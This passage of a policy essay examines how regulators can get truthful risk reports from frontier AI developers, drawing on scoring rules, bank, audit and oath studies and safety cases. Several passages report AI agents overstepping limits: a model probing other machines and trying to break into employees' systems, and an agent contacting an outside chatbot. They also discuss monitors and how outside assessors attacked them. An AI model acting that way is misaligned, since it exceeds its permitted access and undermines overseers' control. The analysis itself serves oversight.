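Whatever the company believes, the honest answer has the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". A false report raises the expected penalty by the square of its distance from the company's true belief, so a company that believes 20% but reports 5% adds 0.15² = 0.0225. That increase is small, and it is only an average. By the company's own estimate, there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen, in which case reporting 5% earns a better score than reporting 20%.

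Now suppose that any answer of 10% or more triggers a review that costs the company €2 million in delays and staff time. The company can avoid the review by reporting 9%, which adds only 0.0121 to its expected penalty. To make honest reporting less expensive than that, a regulator would have to charge more than €165 million per point of penalty (€2 million divided by 0.0121). A company that honestly reported 20% would then owe about €106 million if the event happened and nearly €7 million if it didn't. Regulators are unlikely to fine honest forecasters that much.

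The threshold causes the problem, because a company whose true estimate is a little above it can gain a lot by understating that estimate slightly. Similarly, a department can benefit from one extra "yes" under Canada's scored levels.

Scoring works even worse for rare events. If a company believes a risk is 1% but reports 0.1%, its expected Brier penalty rises by less than 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.00998. Under a logarithmic rule, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, the expected penalty rises by about 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070. But neither rule helps much if the events don't happen. If ten developers each had a true risk of 1% a year, there would be a 60% chance that nothing happened to any of them in five years, and all ten could have reported 0.1% without anyone noticing.

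Officials can't score some probability estimates because nobody ever learns the outcome. If a form asks how likely a disaster would be without any safeguards, and the company keeps its safeguards, nobody will find out. Or an epidemic might start and investigators might fail to establish whether an AI model had helped cause it.

### What banks reported when the number cost them money

Banks have reported their own risks under this kind of incentive for years. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could calculate their required capital from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default in the next year. A bank that made lower estimates needed less capital.

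Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used the gradual introduction of these rules to compare banks' estimates. Supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time, so two banks could estimate the same firm's probability of default in the same year when the estimate affected required capital at only one of them. The comparison used only the 45 banks that had chosen the new system, out of 1,603 German banks in the data.

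For the same firm and year, banks' estimates of the probability of default were typically 22% to 29% lower when they affected required capital (for example, 0.71% to 0.78% instead of 1%). Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose estimates affected capital, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky.

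Behn and colleagues conclude that the incentive affected how well the models worked, and say that their paper isn't about outright fraud. Staff don't seem to have simply typed in smaller numbers, because an existing loan's estimate didn't change significantly when the loan moved to the new system. The underestimates were worse for loans that banks made in the year after the reform than in the year before. Asking for the method may not solve the problem for a regulator, since the estimates were too low even though German supervisors had examined and approved the models and banks had to validate them every year.

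The effect seemed weaker for the few firms that also had a credit rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have been reluctant to report low estimates that a supervisor could compare with the agency's rating.

*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined losses from trading rather than lending. Banks report a figure called value at risk, which in this study was the daily loss that the bank expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A bank that takes more trading risk should report a higher figure, but its losses should still exceed, or "breach", that figure on only one day in 100. Any bank with an accurate model should average about 0.63 breaches per quarter, so frequent breaches suggest that the reported figure was too low.

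The main sample covered 16 large banks from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, with 497 quarterly observations. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit all of them at once. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with capital lower by this amount was understating its risk by about 20%.

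Regulators punished breaches only mildly. They set a bank's required capital at 3 times its reported risk, and used a higher multiplier if the bank had more than four breaches in a year. Begley and colleagues list a multiplier of 3.4 for five breaches and 4 for ten or more. Suppose a bank's true risk figure is $100 million. If it reports this honestly, it needs $300 million in capital. If it reports $80 million and has five breaches, it needs 3.4 × $80 million, or $272 million, which is still less than if it had reported honestly. The higher multiplier cancels out the saving only at eight breaches, when it reaches 3.75, though this ignores the burden of closer supervision.

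Closer supervision also began at five breaches, which may have changed what banks reported. Banks with three or fewer breaches over the previous three quarters could still hope to avoid it, and they averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter. Banks with four to eight could expect it anyway, and they averaged 2.38. Begley and colleagues argue that the second group had less to lose from reporting low figures. They may be right, but this result is less convincing than the one on capital, because the second group contained only 24 observations and banks with many past breaches may simply have had worse models.

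Under-reporting was also worst in a crisis. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall in capital went with 4.35 extra breaches. In the calm years from 2002 to 2006, banks averaged only 0.09 breaches a quarter. They were overstating their risk, perhaps partly to stay clear of the supervisors. Their record in those years would have been a very poor guide to how honestly they reported in 2008.

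Banks resemble frontier developers more than survey respondents do, because both are large companies with a lot to gain from a favourable number. Developers that sign the Code may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They write the criteria for this themselves and can include risk estimates in them, so a high estimate could delay a release.

But the banking results probably can't predict how far a developer would understate its risk. The researchers could compare the banks' figures with thousands of loans and trading days, and the banks knew that supervisors could do the same. Nobody can check a developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe this way, so an understatement of 90% might be as hard to detect as one of 20%.

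### The EU's pooled forecasts

Separating forecasts from the companies that made them can weaken the incentive. According to CADE's account of a March 2026 meeting, the taskforce of Code signatories discussed an arrangement in which developers might answer questions about future risks twice a year, with their answers pooled and anonymised. A developer that expected trouble could then say so without drawing attention to its own model.

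The regulator would lose a good deal if answers were anonymous. It couldn't ask a particular company to explain its answer, or learn over time which companies forecast well, unless an independent party kept the names and scored the forecasts privately. There are also so few developers that people in the industry might guess who wrote an unusual answer.

How the answers are combined would matter too. If five companies put a risk at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40%, the median is 2% and the average is 9.6%. Neither figure shows the most useful information, which is that one company thinks the risk is far higher than the others do. Publishing all five answers without names would show this.

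The taskforce doesn't seem to have announced a decision. The European Commission's page on the Code describes the taskforce as a group chaired by the AI Office to help signatories apply the Code consistently, but it doesn't mention forecasting. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) covers a meeting on 17 July and doesn't mention a decision either. At that meeting, signatories discussed monitoring how people use models after release, and clauses that could let a developer go further because a competitor had deployed something unsafe.

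Signatories to the Code may use pooled forecasts, such as surveys and combined estimates, when they predict how soon they will reach the next risk tier. But a company could anchor on the pooled figure, or copy it into its report instead of making its own forecast, so developers should submit their own estimates before they see anyone else's.

### Which numbers should have consequences?

A regulator can reasonably ask for all of these numbers, but it shouldn't treat them alike.

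| Number | Who can check it | How a regulator could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, with the number of attempts | An inspector with the test logs | Compare companies that ran the same test, and use the result to decide whom to review |
| Probability that outsiders will get past the safeguards within 90 days | Anyone who learns what happened | Score it, and look for companies that are repeatedly too optimistic |
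| Date by which the developer expects to reach the next risk tier | The regulator, if it learns of models used only inside the company | Compare it with what happened, bearing in mind that the company controls its own schedule |
| Probability of a catastrophe | Usually nobody | Ask for a range, the reasons and what changed since the last report, with no automatic penalty for a high answer |

Developers can also game thresholds on measured numbers. If a review begins when 5% of attacks succeed, a developer can avoid it by hiring weaker testers. The regulator would need to specify the test, and preferably who runs it. This is still easier to manage than a threshold on someone's private opinion.

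If answers to the catastrophe question had no consequences, staff would have little reason to do more than copy last quarter's figure. The regulator could instead choose companies for review partly at random, with the chance of selection rising with the reported risk. Suppose a report of 20% meant a 20% chance of the €2 million review, and a report of 9% meant a 9% chance. Lowering the estimate from 20% to 9% would then save the company €220,000 on average, compared with the full €2 million under a fixed 10% threshold. The company would still gain something by understating the risk, but it would no longer have a special reason to report a figure just below 10%.

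## Does requiring evidence with each answer help?

A regulator who sees only a developer's answer, whether in prose, ticks or percentages, usually can't tell if it is true, so a form can also demand evidence. The NeurIPS reviewers exposed some unfounded claims by looking for promised code, but they only had to see whether the code was there. Evidence about AI risk is usually harder to judge, and a company can supply a great deal of it without making its answer easier to check.

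### Four ways to ask

| What the form demands | Example | What a reader can check | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pointer to a document | "See section 4 of the system card." | Whether the document exists and covers the topic | A few minutes of staff time |
| An attached result | The test log, with transcripts | Whether the log supports the answer | Removing trade secrets, personal data and working attacks |
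| The method and sample size | "Six outside testers, 40 hours each, in English only" | Whether the test was hard enough to support the answer | Little time, but it exposes weak tests |
| A structured argument | A claim, the reasons for it and the evidence behind each reason | Whether the conclusion follows, and what it assumes | Weeks of expert work |

A description of the method often provides the most useful evidence for the effort, because the testers can write it in minutes. But the official has to trust the description unless the testers include the log.

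Logs can be too long to read in full, so the EU's Code asks for at least five random samples from each evaluation. Five are enough to show what a test looked like, but not to check a failure rate. If 2% of the model's answers were harmful, five samples would have only about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.98⁵). An official would need 149 samples for a 95% chance.

A company could also keep drawing samples until it liked the result. Even if a third of the answers were harmful, it would need only about eight draws, on average, to get five harmless ones. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the samples itself after the company has committed to a particular log. The company can commit to the log without handing it over by entering the log's cryptographic hash on the form. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone edits even one character. If an inspector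 later recalculates the hash and it matches, nobody has altered the log since, though it may have been incomplete from the start.

The biggest drawback of requiring evidence is probably the need for secrecy. A transcript of a successful attack also shows readers how to attack the model. A regulator can promise to keep such material private or read it on the company's premises, but someone at the company still has to decide what to disclose.

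People can lose their jobs over that decision. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, alleging that they shared confidential information with an outside evaluator without following company procedures, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026). One of them had co-led the company's work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they followed the working norms of the time, and that staff no longer know what is allowed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a regulator that demands evidence could at least make each company name the people who may release it, so that engineers don't have to guess.

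### Claim, argument and evidence

The most demanding kind of evidence is a safety case, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now write them for aircraft, cars and tall buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

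A very small one might look like this:

- **Claim:** An amateur can't get enough help from the released model to make a nerve agent.
- **Argument:** The model knows some of the steps that an amateur lacks, so safety depends on the safeguards. They are good enough if people more skilled than any likely attacker can't get past them.
- **Evidence:** Six professional testers spent 40 hours each trying to get past the safeguards, and none succeeded.

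Most forms leave out the argument, although it exposes the assumptions that connect the test to the claim. Here, the test result is reassuring only if the six testers were more skilled than any likely attacker. It also doesn't cover a thief who copies the model and runs it without the safeguards. An official who reads the argument knows to ask about both. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI framework for supporting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument.

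### The Nimrod's safety case

A document can follow this structure and still be useless. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that a hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, had investigated the loss for the British government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

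The defence company BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

BAE left the Nimrod safety case unfinished, with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the criticisms reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. A hazard could be both, as the fire hazard around the hot pipe was. The safety case also contained many errors of fact and analysis.

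The reviewers had several chances to notice. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task and they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had indicated its approval without reading BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. As a result, he wrote, the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

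BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But the open hazards were a serious fault in the document regardless of what started the fire.

A longer safety case for the Nimrod wouldn't have helped, but a short question might have: "How many hazards have you identified, and how many are still open?" A reviewer could have understood the answer without reading any of the reports. An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster could make the same mistake and assume that the sixth is safe anyway. However, Haddon-Cave studied the Nimrod safety case because the aircraft had crashed, so it can't show how often safety cases fail.

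### Do safety cases work?

Nobody seems to have measured whether safety cases prevent accidents. Industries often change their rules and engineering at about the same time as they adopt safety cases, so a fall in accidents would be weak evidence that safety cases prevent them. The debate relies mostly on case studies and general reasoning.

The main criticism is that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued this in 2011, and wanted engineers to try to show that the system was unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea.

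The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a related objection, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (roughly, they make people reason worse about the evidence). He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does this from the start of a system's development until its retirement. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision.

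But Feakins and colleagues also think AI researchers are in danger of producing it. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash during tests, but most AI safety cases rely on tests of a finished model that found nothing wrong. AI researchers justify these safety cases by pointing to other industries, and Feakins and colleagues object that this justification fails if the researchers leave out those industries' methods.

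I find it hard to see what could prove this defence wrong.

If every failed safety case counts as improper, no failure can be evidence against the method. But the criticism of late testing is still useful for designing forms. Besides asking how the finished model performed, a form can ask what the company decided during development because of a risk, such as which material to remove from the training data.

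### What AI developers offer as evidence

AI companies were already promising something like safety cases in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's plan for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend and explains how the company has reduced them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out a more detailed procedure. OpenAI wants structured safety documents to be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

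According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, the documents should cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. A colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Because the procedure applies during training, it partly addresses the complaint about late testing. OpenAI was still putting the procedure into practice in September.

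On 18 November OpenAI published a broader account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The public gets test results in a system card, but the safety cases go to the company's leaders, its oversight bodies and auditors, so most outsiders can judge the procedure but not the arguments.

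People also need time to follow procedures. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in early October that he was leaving. He blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule, and said its sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its practices. If Robinson is right, requiring more documents could make the rush worse.

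### Tracing one claim

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, used what it learned to build better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

To test the monitoring, the company replayed "a small set" of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and that the ones they missed "were all judged to be low-severity" (OpenAI).

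This is better than a bare assurance, because the company describes a test and admits that the safeguards missed some actions. But "considerably more" could mean nine actions instead of six, or ninety. A form should require the company to give both counts.

OpenAI also gave examples of the actions it considered minor. In one, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. Some readers would disagree that this was minor, and they can do so only because OpenAI published the example. That is a good reason for a form to request examples as well as a severity rating.

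The choice of situations is a bigger problem. OpenAI had improved its safeguards by studying the model's failures, then tested them on situations where the model had failed. The test shows that the safeguards can catch familiar failures, but it is little evidence that they can catch new ones.

Members of the public can work out roughly what the claim means, but they can't repeat the test to check whether it is true, because the situations come from OpenAI's internal systems. An official with the logs could repeat it, and so could the outside assessors announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* if their access included the logs.

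More precise claims can also mislead. OpenAI reports that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An inspector could time this, but the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system took up to 15 minutes to detect that an agent had contacted an outside chatbot. A person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. A regulator who wants to know how long a misbehaving model could keep running should ask for that longer time.

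### Too little to use, too much to read

An automatic check would accept some evidence that is too thin to use, such as the bare link in Anthropic's Hiroshima response or the few sections that some conference authors cited for dozens of checklist items.

Other evidence is too long. If a company attaches 100 pages to each of 30 answers, an official reading at two minutes a page would need 100 hours. Ten companies reporting twice a year would produce 2,000 hours of reading, more than a full-time job. Haddon-Cave put "bureaucratic length" first on his list of faults in the ministry's safety cases. A language model can search 3,000 pages in minutes, so problems in long documents are easier to find than they were in 2004. But the model can search only what the company sent, and an official has to check anything important that it finds.

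The easiest remedy is to require a stated finding with every source. The company would have to write "Two of six testers got past the safeguards (Annex B, page 14)" instead of "see Annex B". An official could then check the sentence in a minute and would easily notice a link to an irrelevant page. The company could still cite its most flattering result, so the form should also ask whether any other test gave a worse one.

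A page limit forces the company to decide what matters, but it also gives it an excuse to leave out bad results. The limit should therefore apply to the answer but not the annexes, which an official can consult when something looks wrong.

A regulator could also demand less evidence for some answers. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules, which meant the model needed stronger safeguards. Like an admitted failure, this finding is fairly believable because it creates more work for the company, although a dangerous ability can also be good advertising. The claim that the new safeguards are strong enough deserves far more scrutiny.

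Asking for the strongest contrary evidence is more promising, but a company will be tempted to offer a harmless weakness. OpenAI's dissent reports reduce this problem by assigning the task to someone whose job is to find flaws, though that person still works for the company. No experiment seems to have tested any of these remedies on AI developers.

If the dissent reports went to a regulator, colleagues could soften their criticism and lawyers would want to edit it. The form could instead ask how many objections the dissenter raised, how many remain unresolved and what the most serious one is. Officials could then request the full report if the answers worried them.

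## Do signatures, penalties and outside checks make answers more truthful?

A company could also lie about how many objections its dissenter raised, and the form alone wouldn't reveal the lie. The strongest reason to doubt that a better form would achieve much is that, if nobody checks the answers, a regulator who replaces a vague question with a precise one may only get a more precise false answer. The OECD publishes Hiroshima responses without assessing their substance. Snap wrote an acceptable assessment of its chatbot only after a regulator threatened to act.

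The easiest remedy is an attestation, a signed statement that the answers are true and complete. For several years, researchers thought they knew how to make attestations more effective.

### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012 five researchers reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Signing first was supposed to make them think about honesty before they could cheat. Moving a signature box costs almost nothing, and Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) report in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* that governments around the world spent time and effort applying the idea.

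The original evidence came from two laboratory experiments with 161 people in total and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. The customers reported their odometer readings and presumably expected to pay more if they drove more. Those who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 26,100 miles since their previous report, compared with 23,700 for those who signed at the bottom. But the two groups' odometer readings already differed by more than 15,000 miles before the experiment, although random assignment should have made them nearly equal.

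Kristal's team, which included all five of the original researchers, ran six new experiments with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first. In the closest repeat of the original experiment, 1,235 people solved puzzles, then reported their own scores and travel expenses for payment. The original had about 30 people per group, so its result could easily have been due to chance.

Somebody fabricated the insurance data, according to *Clusterfake*, a post by Data Colada, a group of researchers who investigate suspicious studies. They don't know for sure who did it, and they also question the data from the first laboratory experiment. The journal has since retracted the 2012 paper.

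A regulator can therefore put the signature wherever it is convenient. One of the original experiments and one of the new ones also included people who didn't sign, and they were about as honest as people who signed at the bottom. Kristal and colleagues consider this too little evidence to settle whether signing helps at all.

### The wording of the promise

A much larger trial compared different promises with no promise. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports on 21,506 people in the UK and the US who earned money in a sorting task and then declared their own earnings. The researchers "taxed" the declared amount at 35% and gave the tax to the Red Cross. Participants could lie without being punished. Most first agreed to one of 21 honesty oaths, which 44 researchers had proposed and selected.

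| Oath | Average share of earnings declared |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3% |
| "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study." | 85.0% |
| A promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% |
| The plain oath, after a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% |
| The plain oath, made "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% |

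Ten of the 21 oaths worked significantly better than no oath. With the most effective one, which named the specific task, 18.5% of players cheated, compared with 31.3% of those who took no oath. Appeals to trust, empathy or the player's good character had little effect.

The evidence that specific wording beats plain wording is weaker than these figures suggest. The oaths differed in effectiveness overall, but none of the other 20 worked significantly better than the plain one after Zickfeld and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons. The researchers' predictions of which oaths would work best barely correlated with the results (0.07), so a regulator shouldn't trust its own instincts about wording either.

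The timing of the oath made a small difference. Players who took it just before reporting declared 87.4% of their earnings, compared with 85.0% for those who took it before the sorting task. Retyping an oath was no better on average than ticking a box, but it seemed to help with the task-specific oath. Players who retyped that oath declared 92.4%, compared with 86.9% for those who ticked a box.

*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a separate set of experiments, found that the average effect was small and that the oath increased dishonesty in one experiment. Researchers still need to repeat the large trial outside an online game, according to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*.

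A frontier developer is also very different from someone playing for a few pounds. The executive who signs may not have run the tests or written the answers, so a twinge of conscience when signing comes too late to change much. The signature is probably more useful for making a named person responsible. For that, the executive should sign a specific statement, because signing only "to the best of my knowledge" gives them a reason to know as little as possible. The statement could be "I have seen the results of all 14 safeguard tests, and section 3 lists every successful attack."

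### Penalties, and what lawyers do about them

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

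The good-faith exception is sensible, because an honest company can study a model carefully and still wrongly conclude that it is safe. But the exception protects opinions much better than it protects reported numbers. A company could defend "we considered our safeguards robust" even after a disaster, though it would struggle to justify reporting no successful attacks when its own logs contained two.

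The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, because a developer counts as large only once that revenue exceeds $500 million. If a false statement lets a company avoid a delay that would cost it $5 million, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody discovers the falsehood, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. The company might worry more about embarrassment, but that also depends on somebody discovering the false statement.

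The EU can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company that deliberately or negligently gives an incorrect, misleading or incomplete reply to a formal request for information. It can also evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale.

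The word "incomplete" matters because a ban on false statements alone gives lawyers a reason to keep answers vague. Suppose that two of six testers got past a developer's safeguards, and an official asks how many succeeded. The company's lawyers might weigh up three replies like this:

| Reply | Under a ban on false or misleading statements | If the regulator can also punish incomplete replies |
|---|---|---|
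| "None" | A violation, if anyone finds out | A violation, if anyone finds out |
| "We tested extensively and are confident in our safeguards" | Hard to prove false, though possibly misleading | Visibly incomplete, because the official asked for a number |
| "Two of six" | No false statement, but likely to prompt more questions | No violation, but likely to prompt more questions |

The vague reply looks safest in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it looks safe only if the question was also vague. For example, "Describe your approach to safeguards" has no complete answer, so it would be hard to fine a company for leaving something out. One reason the wording of a question matters is that the penalty depends on it.

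Some evidence from American securities law suggests that lawyers respond this way, though they often write more rather than less. Companies that faced a greater threat of shareholder lawsuits tended to write more complex risk sections, especially when they had bad news. Courts were also less likely to fault risk warnings that were long and unspecific, which gives lawyers a reason to recommend longer warnings with fewer details.

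The comparison isn't exact, because shareholders can sue over a misleading annual report, whereas only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. A developer's lawyers may therefore worry less in California. But a developer also has to consider how a private litigant might use an admission if the report became public. A regulator can reduce this danger by keeping the most sensitive answers confidential and by stating that an admitted test failure isn't in itself a violation. It shouldn't promise that admitting a failure will have no consequences, because some failures ought to delay a release.

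### When somebody else has the figures

A penalty for lying deters few people if nobody can discover the lie. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) studied this with the Danish tax authority. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest.

Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority. The auditors found that taxpayers had understated this kind of income by less than 1%, but had understated income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment, by more than a third. Taxpayers entered both kinds on a tax return and faced penalties for lying about either, but the authority already had figures to compare with theirs only for the income that employers and banks had reported.

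People with a lot of self-reported income may differ from other people, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the second record kept people honest. The randomized part of the experiment is stronger evidence. People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the next year. Letters warning of an audit also raised the amount declared, and letters that gave a higher chance of an audit raised it more.

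A form could ask developers more questions whose answers someone else also has on record. Outside testers know how many of their attacks succeeded, and could send their results directly to the regulator as well as the company. Cloud suppliers know roughly how much computation a customer has used. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presumably had its own logs from when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. To make use of these records, a form can ask for the names of the testers, the dates and the systems involved.

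Most of what a regulator wants to know about a model that only staff use has no such counterpart, so someone has to check those answers in person.

### Auditors who report what their clients want

Outside audits may not help if the company chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories have had to hire an auditor every year since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution and submit a report in a required format. The regulator could disqualify auditors who cheated, and nobody could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, factories reported paying less for an audit than proper measurements would have cost.

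Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
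- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Most of these auditors had evidently made up or adjusted their figures, choosing numbers that wouldn't attract attention.

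Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

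This is the best evidence that checking matters more than wording. None of the four changes was a new form, yet the reports became far more truthful. I know of no change to a question's wording that has had a comparable effect on an organisation with something to hide.

But the engineers could check the auditors only because the reports contained a number for a named pollutant at a known place. Nobody could have rechecked a statement like "the plant takes its environmental responsibilities seriously." A regulator that plans to check answers needs to ask questions whose answers can be checked. Such questions are much less useful to a regulator that doesn't plan to check the answers.

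The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Smoke is far easier to measure than whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a question on which two competent AI evaluators could honestly disagree.

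### Letters from the regulator

A regulator can read the answers and write back, which is cheaper than an audit. SEC staff do this with American companies' annual reports. They send a "comment letter" asking a company to explain or expand a passage, and later publish the correspondence.

SEC comment letters seem to influence even companies that don't receive one. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters*, found that companies that had received no letter about their risk disclosures changed them more the next year if SEC staff had written to the industry leader, a close rival or many other companies in the industry. After a letter to the leader, these companies' disclosures also became more specific to their own business. *Relative Risk Revisions and SEC Scrutiny*, a thesis, reports that companies that did receive letters about risk increased their risk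 disclosure the following year.

SEC staff don't choose companies at random, so some of this may have happened anyway. If a new danger threatens a whole industry, staff may write to the leading company about that danger just as its rivals start to describe it. The research also conflicts on what satisfies the staff. Brown and colleagues found that companies that became more specific were less likely to get a letter about their new filings, but there is also evidence that standardised risk sections attract fewer letters.

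The EU's AI Office could try the same thing by publishing the questions it sends to developers, with the secrets removed. There are so few frontier developers that every compliance team would read the questions. If the Office asked one company how many of its testers succeeded, the others would probably include that figure in their next report. They might also learn which phrases satisfied the officials, so the Office should vary what it asks.

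### Assessors inside the companies

AI companies began to let outside assessors into their offices in 2026. In March, one employee of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The assessors couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

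Both companies have since made longer-term arrangements. Anthropic described its own in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
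| Control over publication | No veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| What the company can remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

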